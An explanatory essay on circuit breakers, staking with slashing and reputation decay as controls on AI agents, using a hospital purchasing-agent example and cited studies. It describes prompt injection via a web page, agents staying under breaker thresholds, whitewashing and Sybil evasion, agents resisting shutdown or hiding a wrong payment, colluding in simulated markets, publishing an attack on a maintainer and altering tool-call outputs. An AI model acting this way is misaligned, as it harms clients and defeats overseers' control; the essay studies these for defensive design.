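# Circuit breakers, staking and slashing, and reputation decay as controls on misbehaving AI agents

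## The three levers and where they come from

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts through tools, accounts or payments with limited human supervision. It can buy goods, hire other agents and hold a client's money, and often nobody reviews its actions beforehand. This section introduces three of the automatic controls that researchers have proposed for such agents. A circuit breaker slows or freezes an agent, or a group of agents, when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Staking with slashing requires a deposit before an agent may take part, and takes some or all of it after someone establishes a violation. Reputation decay lowers an agent's score on a schedule, so the score stays high only if the agent keeps behaving well.

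Suppose a software firm runs a purchasing agent for hospitals. The firm is the agent's Operator, the party that can change, stop or replace it. One hospital has approved forty merchants, and for a year the agent pays only those. Then it starts paying merchants the hospital hasn't approved. The cause might be a faulty update, an instruction that a fraudster hid on a web page the agent reads, or a kickback to the Operator.

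Suppose the payment system suspends an agent's payment credentials for a day after three off-list payments within an hour. This suspension is a freeze, which is temporary, rather than a permanent exclusion. It blocks the fourth payment but doesn't recover the money from the first three, which have already gone through.

The deposit takes effect later and affects a different party. The Operator put $5,000 into escrow, where a third party or a program holds funds until set conditions are met, before the agent could serve hospitals. A verifier (the person, institution or program that decides whether a violation occurred) compares the payment log with the approved list and finds that the agent committed a violation. The escrow holder then sends part of the deposit to the hospital.

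Reputation is the slowest of the three. The agent began Monday with a score of 90 out of 100. Decay limits how long its clean year keeps protecting it, but only new bad ratings can lower the score in response to what happened on Monday. If the score loses a tenth of its value each week, it will fall to about 66 after three weeks without new good ratings, and the agent will no longer qualify for hospital contracts in a marketplace that reserves them for agents above 70.

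Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, write all three levers as exact rules in SWARM, a framework for simulating populations of agents. Their circuit breaker freezes an agent for a fixed number of rounds when its running toxicity, the average estimated probability that its accepted interactions are harmful, passes a threshold, or when its violations pass a maximum count. Their staking rule sets a minimum deposit and slashes it at a fixed rate after a violation. Their decay rule multiplies every score *r* by a factor λ between 0 and 1 at the end of each round:

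r ← λ · r

With λ at 0.95, the setting in five of their seven scenarios, a score with no new additions loses half its value in about fourteen rounds. The term "circuit breaker" also names an unrelated technique from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which trains a model to divert the internal representations behind a harmful answer before the answer is complete. Aiersilan and Savitt blur the two by citing that paper for their freezes.

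### Deterrence, containment and selection

If violations fall after a marketplace installs these levers, two possible causes are deterrence and containment. Deterrence means that the threat of a penalty changes conduct: an Operator turns down a kickback because it could lose its deposit, or tests an update it would otherwise have shipped untested. Containment means that the freeze stops further harm whatever the Operator's motives, so it works as well on a faulty update as on a fraud. In *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of his 1968 article on the economics of crime, Becker (1974) made the same point about prisons: replacing a fine with imprisonment reduces offences at least temporarily, because people cannot commit them while locked up.

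Selection means that bad agents lose access or leave, and it doesn't require any agent to improve. For example, in *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing economies of autonomous agents, an anomaly flag leads to slashing and a lower reputation score. The lower score reduces what the agent earns per task, and once the score falls below a minimum, the agent can no longer take part.

The distinction matters most when interpreting violation counts. Suppose ten of the hundred agents in a marketplace each make five off-list payments a week. A circuit breaker that keeps all ten frozen cuts the weekly count from fifty to zero by blocking their payments, whether or not the threat of a freeze deters anyone. If nothing about the ten has changed when the freeze is lifted, the fifty weekly violations resume. If their Operators leave the marketplace instead, the count stays at zero permanently, even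 though no one's conduct has changed. Detecting deterrence requires checking whether agents that remain free to violate do so less often.

Staking can also select against honest firms. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models reputation in markets of AI agents and points out that a heavier stake can weaken the incentive to cheat while making honest operation more expensive. A small honest firm may then leave the market before a well-funded dishonest one.

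### What a penalty has to cost

Becker's starting assumption is that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. For an offender who cares only about average returns and not about risk, this reduces to a short condition. Let G be the gain from a violation, F the penalty, and p the probability of paying it. The penalty deters when

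p × F ≥ G

A violation worth 100 with a 20% chance of being caught needs a penalty of 500 to bring its expected gain to zero. The 500 is the total loss on being caught, so if the verifier makes the offender hand back the 100, the further penalty need only be 400. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, starts from the fine and calculates the expected punishment: a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine is an expected punishment of $100.

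Becker defines the probability in this formula, p, as the share of offences that end in conviction, which is smaller than the share that anyone notices. For the purchasing agent, somebody has to spot the payments, a verifier has to find a violation, and the penalty has to reach the Operator. If those steps succeed 50%, 80% and 50% of the time, respectively, p is 20%, even though monitoring catches half of the violations.

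The penalty F includes slashed money, income lost during a freeze, and future business lost when an agent's reputation is damaged. Gatta and colleagues bring reputation into the calculation through this lost business. In their model, an agent's record attracts work, and at each point the agent can either keep earning from that record or take what clients have entrusted to it, destroying the record and starting again from a worse position. The reputation part of F is close to zero when a new identity is easy to get and a credible record is quick to rebuild. Abandoning a bad record and returning under a new name is called whitewashing, and it is the standard weakness of reputation schemes.

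There are good reasons not to rely on rare audits and an enormous deposit to control agents, even though p and F multiply. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society minimises its losses by pushing the probability of conviction towards zero and the penalty very high, because catching people costs money and threatening them costs little. But he also cited estimates for seven felonies in American states in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect on offending than the severity of punishment. Those estimates were for human offenders in the 1960s, and the ratio may not carry over to software firms. Stigler gave a more general reason, which he called marginal deterrence. A thief who loses his hand for taking five dollars may as well take $5,000. Similarly, an Operator that forfeits its entire deposit at the first off-list payment has no deposit left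 to protect at the second.

Stigler also noted that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it narrows the gap in expected punishment between obeying and offending. If the verifier penalises a violating agent 20% of the time and a compliant one 5% of the time, only the difference of 15 percentage points deters. The penalty needed to deter a violation that gains 100 then rises from 500, the figure without false positives, to about 667.

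A deposit cannot deter a violation that nobody chose. If the purchasing agent follows a hidden instruction on a web page, the deposit does not prevent the resulting payment, although the risk of losing the deposit may have led the Operator to build better filters beforehand. The freeze stops the next payment whether or not anyone chose the violation.

### Exchanges, bonds and ratings

The financial circuit breaker dates from the stock market crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones fell 508 points in a day, to 1,738. Chicago Fed's *Circuit Breakers* (1998) reports that unprecedented volume overwhelmed the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system, the Federal Reserve's own payment network suffered delays and stoppages, and banks could not tell which customers were still creditworthy. Trading in some contracts stopped without a plan. A group of American financial regulators concluded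 that planned halts would be better, provided that they were rare and that all the linked markets stopped together. In October 1988 the exchange adopted a one-hour halt after a fall of 250 points and a two-hour halt after 400. By the time of the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the triggers were falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500. Either of the first two stops trading for fifteen minutes, and the third ends the trading day.

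Such a halt does not punish anyone, and it can happen when nobody has done anything wrong. It is meant to give payment and credit systems time to catch up, so it is purely containment as defined above.

Programmers borrowed the name for a pattern closer to an agent freeze. When one program calls another across a network and the other stops responding, the waiting calls pile up and can bring down healthy systems. The pattern, which Michael Nygard's book *Release It* popularised, wraps the call in a small monitor. In the sample code of the article *Circuit Breaker* (2014), five failures trip the breaker, after which every further call returns an error immediately without reaching the failing service. After an interval, the breaker lets one trial call through and resets if that call succeeds. Designers of agent freezes will want both the ability to act on a single component and the built-in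 means of restoring it. However, the pattern assumes that nobody is deliberately keeping the service at four failures to avoid tripping the breaker, which an Operator that profits from violations has reason to do.

Staking descends from an old practice in construction, the performance bond, in which a bank or insurer guarantees to pay the client if the contractor does not finish the work. Proof-of-stake blockchains apply the idea to strangers, who deposit currency for the right to confirm transactions. On Ethereum, for instance, the protocol destroys part of the deposit of anyone who signs two contradictory records. Staking suits AI agents somewhat less well, because their misconduct can be harder to prove. Two contradictory signatures are proof of the offence, and any computer can check them. An agent's payment to a merchant missing from an approved list is nearly as easy to prove if the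 list is current, but careless purchasing from an approved merchant is not.

Reputation scores come from online marketplaces, where buyers rate sellers they will never meet. Such scores tend to merge how favourable the ratings are with how much evidence supports them, and Gatta and colleagues separate the two. Five perfect ratings give the same average as five thousand, but should not attract the same contracts. Marketplaces also back the score with a central platform that can suspend sellers, keep transaction histories and ask for business credentials, so a seller who misbehaves risks more than a bad rating. Decay is an addition to the marketplace model, and Aiersilan and Savitt say its purpose is to stop agents from "coasting on historical goodness".

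Developers have begun to build the corresponding parts for AI agents. In Gatta and colleagues' chronology, the x402 protocol came first, in May 2025. It lets software pay for data or computing through ordinary web requests. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard proposed in August 2025, adds public registries for agents' identities, reputations and validation records. ERC-8183, another proposed standard, from February 2026, adds escrow. A client funds a task, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether the money goes to the agent or back to the client. Anyone can create a new identity on networks of this kind at little cost, so no particular person has to answer for the public records.

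### The proposal for agent markets

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out how the levers might work together. They argue that general-purpose AI might first appear as a network of specialised agents that trade skills with one another, rather than as a single system capable of everything. Safety work on individual models would then miss capabilities that arise from the network. They propose confining such agents to supervised markets and building the controls into the markets' rules.

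Identity comes first in practice. To enter, every agent, including those created by other agents, would need a cryptographic identifier bound to its owner's verified legal identity. This addresses whitewashing and the Sybil attack, in which one party runs many identities that appear independent.

The suggested triggers for the circuit breakers include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group's unusual control over resources, and the rate at which agents produce new tools. The responses range from raising transaction costs or limiting the request rate for particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity in the market. After a halt, full operation resumes only once analysts have classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

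Before taking on a high-consequence task, an agent would have to place a bond in escrow. A smart contract, which is a blockchain program that holds funds and pays them out by fixed rules, would hold the bond. If an independent AI overseer verifies malicious or negligent conduct, the bond goes to the injured party or to an insurance pool. An agent's access would depend on its reputation, and after a breach of trust it could immediately lose its credentials and the use of its staked assets. The hospital in the example would know which company stood behind the purchasing agent, the agent would be slowed at the first burst of odd payments, and the hospital would have a claim on the bond.

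Tomašev and colleagues propose all of this without testing it in an experiment or simulation. They give no threshold values, no formula for the bond and no rule for how reputation should decay. The proposal is meant for a future large-scale network, and they say that many of the measures have yet to be fully developed in practice. They also think advanced agents will probably learn to stay just below any fixed circuit-breaker threshold, so they suggest keeping the trigger conditions hidden and changing them. Stock exchanges, by contrast, publish their triggers, and traders plan around them.

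The design relies on defence in depth, the principle that several imperfect safeguards can be strong in combination if they fail for largely unrelated reasons. It is doubtful that these three levers meet that condition. If the fraudster in the hospital case gets his firm onto the approved list, the count of off-list payments stays at zero and the breaker never trips. The verifier compares the log with the list and finds no violation, so the deposit isn't slashed. The orders look routine, so the agent keeps getting good ratings, which renew its reputation score. All three levers fail because of one corrupted record, and a larger deposit or faster decay would not prevent this.

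## Whom a penalty reaches and whether it changes behaviour

The $5,000 deposit in the hospital example belongs to the software firm that runs the purchasing agent, so the agent loses nothing when the escrow holder pays part of it to the hospital. Slashing can improve the agent's conduct only if somebody who controls the agent reacts to the loss, or if information about the loss reaches the agent in a form that changes what it does next. Before choosing thresholds or amounts, a designer therefore has to decide whose behaviour the penalty should change and check that the penalty reaches that party.

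A penalty could fall on the AI model that picks the actions, the Operator, or the legal owner, meaning the person or company a court would hold responsible. The Operator and the owner are often the same firm, but a hospital group could own an agent that a contractor runs.

### The routes from penalty to conduct

A language model chooses its next action from the text in front of it, called its context: its instructions, the record of earlier steps, and whatever its tools return. Suppose the payment system adds a line to the context stating that it suspended the agent's credentials after three off-list payments, and that a fourth will cost the Operator $1,000. The model may then choose differently, although the model itself has not changed. The effect lasts only as long as the line stays in the context, so the penalty has no influence on the model if the agent starts its next task with a blank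 record.

Training would have a more durable effect. A developer could collect records of penalised actions and train the model to take them less often. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, suggest this as future work, with a model trained to maximise profit minus penalties. But many Operators rent their model from another company, and slashing an Operator's deposit gives that company neither the records nor much reason to retrain. Training on penalties may also teach the model to commit violations that the verifier misses, because only detected violations reduce its reward.

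Becker's condition for deterrence fits the Operator best, because a firm that expects to lose money can test its updates, rewrite the agent's instructions, switch to another model or turn the agent off. However, the condition assumes that whoever gains from the violation also pays the penalty. Suppose a contractor configures the purchasing agent and takes a $400 kickback on each off-list order, while the deposit belongs to the firm. A 25% chance of losing $2,000 costs the firm $500 per order on average, which is more than the kickback. The contractor himself loses nothing, so the penalty deters him only if the firm finds out and passes the loss on to him.

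Legal liability can go beyond the deposit to the owner's other assets, if there are any. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a law review article, gives liability two purposes: compensating injured parties and making the companies that develop and operate agents more careful. It is hard to decide which company to hold liable, because one may have built the model, another the agent, and a third may be using it. Under traditional agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, whether a person is liable for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control they exercise over the agent. Applied naively to software, this rule would reward an Operator for supervising its agent less.

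### Why ordinary sanctions fit agents badly

Kolt compares AI agents with human agents such as brokers and company directors. Traditional remedies appeal to these people's own interests, rewarding loyalty with a share of the profits and punishing betrayal with fines, loss of a licence, prison or disgrace. An AI agent does not by default value money, freedom or its reputation. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observed that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and maximise whatever someone programmed them to maximise.

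Penalties also tend to address motivation when the actual fault is a lack of competence. Motivation is the problem when a director enriches himself at the shareholders' expense. But when an AI customer service agent misstates company policy in response to an unusual question, fining it would not teach it the policy.

Kolt thinks that building agents to value money or their own continued operation, so that penalties deter them, could backfire. He cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who argued that a program that cares about its own resources has a conflict of interest whenever it works for somebody else. A milder conflict arises if the purchasing agent is instructed to protect the Operator's deposit. If the agent discovers that it paid the wrong merchant last week, telling the hospital would help recover the money but put the deposit at risk, so the instruction gives the agent a reason to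 keep quiet. An agent that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown, which is one of the main ways of stopping a misbehaving agent, and to resist a freeze, for instance by obtaining spare payment credentials in advance.

How much of this applies today depends on whether agents already have such interests. Kolt calls the evidence for self-interest in current agents limited but growing. If agents become more self-interested, penalties will influence them more, and they will have more reason to evade those penalties.

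A penalty can still work through the Operator. Companies do not feel fines either, a parallel that Kolt credits to the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, yet fines on companies can work because people inside them lose money or their jobs. Kolt recommends placing liability on those who develop and operate agents, and he notes an argument that producers of AI systems may be very sensitive to reputational damage. His objection defeats the idea of punishing the software, but a deposit can still discipline the firm, provided the firm can foresee and prevent the conduct in question.

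The objection doesn't apply to containment either, since a freeze works whatever the agent values. But Kolt points out that terminating an agent in a high-stakes setting may cause large losses, and a hospital that depends on the purchasing agent for surgical supplies can't do without it for long.

An Operator can also give an agent a temporary reason to avoid penalties through the task instructions. An agent told to maximise a firm's profit has a reason to avoid fines on that firm while those instructions stand. Nobody has to train the model to value money in general, but the penalty must appear in the context and count against the goal in the instructions. A fine doesn't count against the goal of an agent told only to buy what the hospital orders, so that agent has no such reason.

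### Sanctions for agents that keep no memory

Many agents carry nothing over from one task to the next, so an agent sanctioned in one round may not know about it in the next. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) starts from this problem and designs rules for agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base. It borrows graduated sanctions from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities govern shared resources. An offender first gets a warning, then a limit on how often it may act, then a suspension of privileges, and eventually a ban. Penalties escalate faster for coordinated manipulation than for poor content.

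According to Johnson, the ladder deters agents that have a memory and Operators that pay attention. For agents without memory, or with Operators that do not respond, it only contains the damage. Reducing an agent from sixty payments an hour to six cuts the harm it can do per hour by 90%, even if neither the agent nor anyone at the firm knows about the limit. A warning to such an agent achieves nothing, so the early steps of a ladder, which make sense for people, can simply delay containment. A designer who can't tell whether anyone reads the warnings would do better to begin with a rate limit.

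Under the protocol, agents and Operators can look up an agent's current standing. At higher levels of the ladder, the system also notifies the Operator, which can pause, repair and resume the agent. A designer could also insert the agent's standing into its context at the start of every task, so that even an agent without memory would have the information it needs to respond.

Johnson also separates broken agents from hostile ones. An agent that makes random errors, such as duplicate or badly formatted submissions, goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue. Quarantine doesn't move the agent up the ladder, but the ordinary sanctions apply if nobody repairs it within a set period. Systematic errors suggest intent, and do count towards the ladder. This distinction suits the competence problem that Kolt describes, but it gives a dishonest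 Operator a reason to mix random mistakes with deliberate ones. Johnson simulated the wider protocol with 100 agents and seven types of behaviour. The simulation never exercised the graduated sanctions, so it provides no evidence on whether they deter or contain misbehaviour.

### What agents did when they faced sanctions

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested fines and suspensions in a simulated market. Two language-model agents acted as rival firms selling the same two products. Each round, the agents chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The set-up came from a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which agents that never communicated soon divided the market by concentrating on the product their own firm could make more cheaply. The agents had instructions to maximise their firm's long-run profit. Unlike Johnson's stateless agents, they had memory,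 because they saw up to thirty rounds of market history and kept written notes between rounds.

The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs in each. The first had no rules. In the second, the agents' context contained a written ban on collusion and on dividing the market, and a statement that someone might be monitoring them. In the third, a program checked each firm's output for signs of market division and applied penalties. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of its profit for the round, and as a last resort a suspension that forced its output to zero for several rounds. Every round, each agent received a notice of its status and how to recover good standing.

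The study scored collusion by how far each run departed from the outcome that economic theory predicts for firms that do not cooperate. A run counted as severe if, for example, one firm's specialisation in a single product exceeded that benchmark by more than 150%. Collusion was severe in 50% of the runs without rules, 44.4% of those with the written ban and 5.6% of those with penalties. The average score fell under penalties in all six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The written ban had inconsistent effects, with the average score falling when two Grok-4 Fast agents competed but rising when two GPT-5 Mini agents did.

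Severe runs fell from 45 to 5 because the agents chose different quantities. Suspension was the only penalty that stopped a firm from producing, and the program imposed it only 12 times in 90 runs, too few for blocked production to explain the fall.

It is less clear that the threat of a fine caused the change. The notices also advised firms to diversify across products and stated how many clean rounds they still needed for relief. An agent could have produced the same result just by following this advice. The written ban on specialising had achieved little, which is some evidence that the fines mattered. But unlike the ban, which was a fixed text, the notices gave each agent fresh feedback about its own behaviour. The experiment did not include a condition with the same notices and no fines, which would have separated the two explanations.

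The threat of penalties did not prevent most violations either. The notices mentioned possible penalties throughout, but the program still acted against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines in total. Penalties seem to have corrected behaviour afterwards more than they deterred it beforehand, though some of those actions may have been false positives. The program penalised specialisation and market concentration, and the collusion score measured the same two things, so agents that restrained competition in some other way might have scored well. Total profits fell by about 16%, which suggests that competition increased, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the fines.

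Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents punish one another. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the seven. A contributor got back only about 0.23 of each token, so an agent that kept all 20 ended the round about 15.4 tokens better off than if it had contributed them. If all seven contributed everything, though, each would end the round 12 tokens better off than if nobody contributed.

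Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members of the sanctioning group received 20 more tokens, and could spend one to take three from another member or to give another member one. If the other six members each spent one token on punishing a free-rider, it would lose 18 tokens, more than the 15.4 it gained by free-riding. Agents that were willing to punish therefore needed few tokens to deter free-riding.

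| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier study | 18.3 | 92.9% in final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama contributed about as much as people did, but used roughly one punishment for every seventeen rewards. GPT-4o agents almost never punished one another, so experience of punishment can't explain their contributions. The o3-mini agents always joined the sanctioning group, but they stuck to contributions of around 10 tokens, and the sanctions did not push them higher. o1-mini mostly chose the group without sanctions, where it could free-ride without being punished. One reason it gave was that this group had no mechanism to enforce cooperation.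 This suggests that o1-mini took penalties seriously enough to avoid them, but Kolt cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it decides.

Because the agents chose their own group, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues can't show how a compulsory sanction would have affected the same models. The models they tested also date from 2024 and early 2025, and they could afford to run two of the reasoning models only once. Still, o1-mini's choices suggest that if a marketplace makes its deposit optional, the Operators it most needs to deter may decline to post one.

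*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) examines whether agents will adopt penalties, rather than how they respond to them. It places five agents in charge of a shared fishery, where they write rules as short programs and vote on them. The rules can penalise excessive catches or expel a member. The agents wrote rules that would have saved the group, including rules for expulsion, and then voted them down. This result is a reason for marketplaces not to let agents decide whether to adopt penalties.

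### Coming back under a new name

All of these experiments kept the same players throughout, so no firm in the simulated market could close after a fine and reopen as a new firm with a clean status. An agent on an open network can do this in seconds, and some of the three controls are more vulnerable to it than others.

A freeze blocks an identifier, which in Johnson's protocol is an API key (a code that lets a program use a service). If the service issues keys freely, a suspended agent can carry on with another one. Kolt notes that agents can create other agents to help with a task, so freezing the original may leave its subagents running without needing a new key. Changing names is less effective against slashing, because the money is already gone and a new name needs a new deposit. But a repeat offender can still use a new name to avoid higher penalties for repeat offences, and an Operator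 that expects a penalty may withdraw its deposit before the verifier reaches a finding.

A reputation score is the easiest to escape. Johnson scores an agent by the formula

r = α / (α + β)

where α starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each good outcome, and β starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each bad one. Ignoring decay, an agent with three good outcomes and nine bad ones has a score of 4/14, or about 0.29. If it abandons that record and registers again, its score is 1/2. Whitewashing pays whenever the starting score is worth more than the record left behind.

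Johnson's defence is to treat newcomers differently whatever their score. Until an agent has completed a minimum number of interactions, it cannot review other agents' work, and its own contributions go to a separate queue for closer scrutiny. He also expects agents to pass through such stages much faster than people do, because they work around the clock and taking part requires few resources. That speed weakens the defence, since a returning offender may complete a fifty-interaction probation in an afternoon. A minimum period in days, or a cap on the value of the contracts a newcomer can take, would be harder to get around by working quickly.

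Distrust of newcomers does some harm that no rule can eliminate. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, analyses a large population of players who meet at random, choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and can change their names freely. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by putting up with poor treatment until they have built a good record, because a cheat who takes a new name then has to start again as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick proved that, when players sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement sustains significantly more cooperation.

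In a hypothetical market, an agent can gain $400 by cheating a client, but everyone then learns what it did. To make it unprofitable to cheat and start again under a new name, the market must ensure that a new agent earns at least $400 less during its probation than an established one would. Honest newcomers bear the same loss because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats. If 500 honest newcomers join in a year, they lose at least $200,000 in total. Treating newcomers well from the first day would save them this money but make cheating profitable again.

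If the market charges a $400 entry fee instead of the dues, it can trust newcomers immediately, but it loses every agent that would have earned less than $400 by joining. The fee has to be non-refundable, because an Operator that cheats gets an ordinary deposit back when it leaves unless the verifier finds the violation first.

A Sybil attack uses many names at the same time rather than one after another. If a breaker trips at an agent's third off-list payment in an hour, an Operator running twenty apparently independent purchasing agents can make two such payments with each, or forty an hour, without triggering a freeze. The agents can also give one another good ratings. With an entry fee of $400 per name, twenty names cost $8,000, but the Operator will pay if the fraud earns more. Counting payments per owner instead of per agent would trip the breaker at the third payment, if the payment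 system knows who the owner is.

### What the remedies cost

The remedies differ in how much they reveal about the people behind an agent and in whom they shut out.

| Remedy | Effect on a returning offender | Cost to privacy | Cost to open access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on newcomers | It serves the probation again | None | Honest newcomers serve it too |
| Entry fee | It pays again for every name | Small, unless the payment reveals the payer | Shuts out agents that would earn less than the fee |
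| Public registry, open to anyone | None, because it can register again | An agent's history becomes public | None |
| One permanent pseudonym per person | A ban lasts | The issuer knows who joined, but not under which pseudonym | Shuts out people who cannot prove they are not already members |
| Verified owner | Bans and debts follow the owner | A named person or firm stands behind each record | Shuts out owners without accepted documents |

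A registry alone does the least to prevent whitewashing, although it is the part developers have already begun to build. Kolt describes related proposals for agent identifiers, which would show when an AI agent is involved in an activity. Identifiers help an investigator trace what a given agent did, but they don't stop its Operator from registering another agent unless registration requires a fee or proof of ownership.

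Friedman and Resnick suggested the permanent pseudonym as a way to keep anonymity. An intermediary checks each person once and certifies a single pseudonym for a given market, using an encryption technique that hides the pseudonym from the intermediary. A person who cheats can't get a second one, so freezes, bans and bad ratings stay with that person without revealing anyone's name. But an injured client still doesn't know whom to sue, so legal liability can't be enforced and the deposit is the only money a penalty can take.

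Penalties can reach an owner both commercially and legally only if the owner's identity is verified, so Tomašev and colleagues require verified identity for entry to their proposed markets. This reduces privacy, because a hospital's orders reveal what it treats and a firm's agents reveal its suppliers. One compromise is for a trusted party to hold the owner's name and disclose it only after a verifier finds a violation. Hospitals buying surgical supplies can reasonably insist on at least this arrangement. In a market where agents sell each other data for a few cents per request, checking documents could cost more than the frauds it prevents, so limits on newcomers or a small fee would be more proportionate.

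Verification also has to cover the people who control a company. If a market accepts any registered company as an owner, a new identity costs no more than a new company, and an Operator that expects to gain $50,000 from a fraud will pay a few hundred dollars to incorporate again. Checking the people in control makes verification slower, more intrusive, and harder for a small foreign firm to pass.

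## Defining a violation and proving it

Once a market knows who is responsible for an agent, a verifier must still decide whether the agent broke a rule, and every penalty depends on that decision. If the verifier decided by coin toss, honest and dishonest Operators would lose their deposits equally often. By Stigler's argument about convicting the innocent, this would deter nobody, however large the deposits were.

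### Rules a program can check and rules that need judgement

A program can check the rule "make no payment above $500" by comparing each payment with that limit. Checking "act in the hospital's interest" takes judgement, and two careful people could disagree about the same record. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) call the first kind of rule objective and the second subjective, and point out that whether a rule is objective can depend on the agent as well as the wording. Suppose the hospital must approve every new merchant. If a buyer approves one by clicking a button that stores the merchant, the amount and the time, a program can match the approval to the payment. If she types "fine, go ahead" into a chat, someone has to interpret what she agreed to.

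A designer can often replace a rule that requires judgement with several checkable ones. "Buy carefully" might become a list of merchants, a cap on each payment and a limit on orders per day. The replacements are cruder, so they will miss some careless purchases and flag some sensible ones. For example, Hua and colleagues turned an office policy into a program. The policy required the agent to read a document before sharing it outside the company. The program flagged an agent even though its user had named the file and asked for it to go to an outside colleague. Other rules, such as a ban on defamation, have no checkable substitute. When a software project rejected an agent's code, the agent published an article attacking the maintainer. A record of that action would contain the whole article, but no simple program could determine whether it was defamatory.

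More evidence doesn't help when the dispute is about what a word means. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, ran a market on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July 2025. He then went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Traders could all see the photographs but disagreed about whether a suit needs a tie or matching pieces. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that more than $200 million in trading depended on the answer, which was eventually "no".

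Such questions should be settled before anyone has money at risk, because an Operator can't plan its conduct around a rule whose meaning is decided only after the deposit is in escrow. On Polymarket, the people who write the market questions occasionally clarify them later. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,549 such clarifications for about 185,500 questions and matched them to the formal requests for an answer that they affected. In 83% of the matches, the clarification came after the request had been made but before anyone had proposed an answer.

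### How Verifiable Agent Insurance works

Hua and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a system that covers only checkable rules. An Operator stakes money on specific promises about its agent. For the purchasing agent, the system would work as follows.

The Operator first registers a promise that the agent will pay only approved merchants and keep each payment under a cap. The promise consists of a small program that tests for violations, the settings it needs (here the merchant list and the cap), and a fixed payout, say $200. The Operator deposits a reserve in a smart contract, enough to cover at least one payout. The contract also stores a hash of the program and another of the settings. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, so the Operator can't quietly add a merchant to the list afterwards.

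All the agent's tool calls pass through one point in its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Recording software at that point logs the name, inputs and result of each call, along with any approval the user gave. The Operator keeps these records because they may contain private data, but after each record the software signs a hash of everything logged so far and sends it to the hospital. By default, it also publishes a hash on a blockchain after every ten records or thirty seconds. If the Operator later deletes the record of an off-list payment, the remaining records won't match the hash the hospital holds.

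A hospital that spots an off-list payment files a challenge and posts a bond, and the contract sets aside $200 from the reserve. The Operator then has three days to send its records to the verifier, which checks them against the hashes and runs the registered program on them. If the program finds a violation, or if the records are missing or don't match the hashes, the hospital receives the $200 and gets its bond back. Otherwise the $200 returns to the reserve and the Operator keeps the bond. Because the hospital wins when records are missing, the Operator gains nothing by withholding them.

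Hua and colleagues filed sixteen test challenges on Base, a low-cost network built on Ethereum. In two of them, an agent wrote a file outside its permitted folder, and the Operator deleted the entry before publishing any hash. The verifier ruled against the Operator when there was a signed hash from the user, but found no violation when there wasn't. Users who don't keep their own copies are therefore exposed to tampering until the next hash goes onto the blockchain.

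All of this assumes faithful recording. The Operator must install the recording software unmodified at every point where the agent can act, and the agent must be unable to alter it or to work through another agent that has no recorder. Hashes prove that nobody changed a record after the software made it, but they can't reveal an action that the software never recorded. An Operator that takes kickbacks has a reason to leave one payment route unrecorded. Agents may also interfere. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the platform Hugging Face. The agents altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators reviewed. Even faithful records can lack detail. If an agent deletes files with an operating system command, the log contains the command but not a list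 of the deleted files.

The system also depends on an honest and prompt verifier, because the contract pays out on whatever verdict it receives. Hua and colleagues suggest that the Operator could instead supply a cryptographic proof that the check ran correctly, but they have not built this. Even with an honest verifier, an Operator that knows how to trigger a violation could do so in its own session and claim its own reserve before real victims file.

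### What the program caught and missed

Hua and colleagues tested the system on recorded runs, each a complete attempt at a task, from three benchmarks. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads while handling banking, email or travel. In τ³-bench, agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. ClawsBench consists of office tasks. The researchers first used the records each benchmark's harness already produced. For τ³-bench and ClawsBench, they then changed the harness to log more information in a structured form, for instance by having the agent ask customers to approve the exact action.

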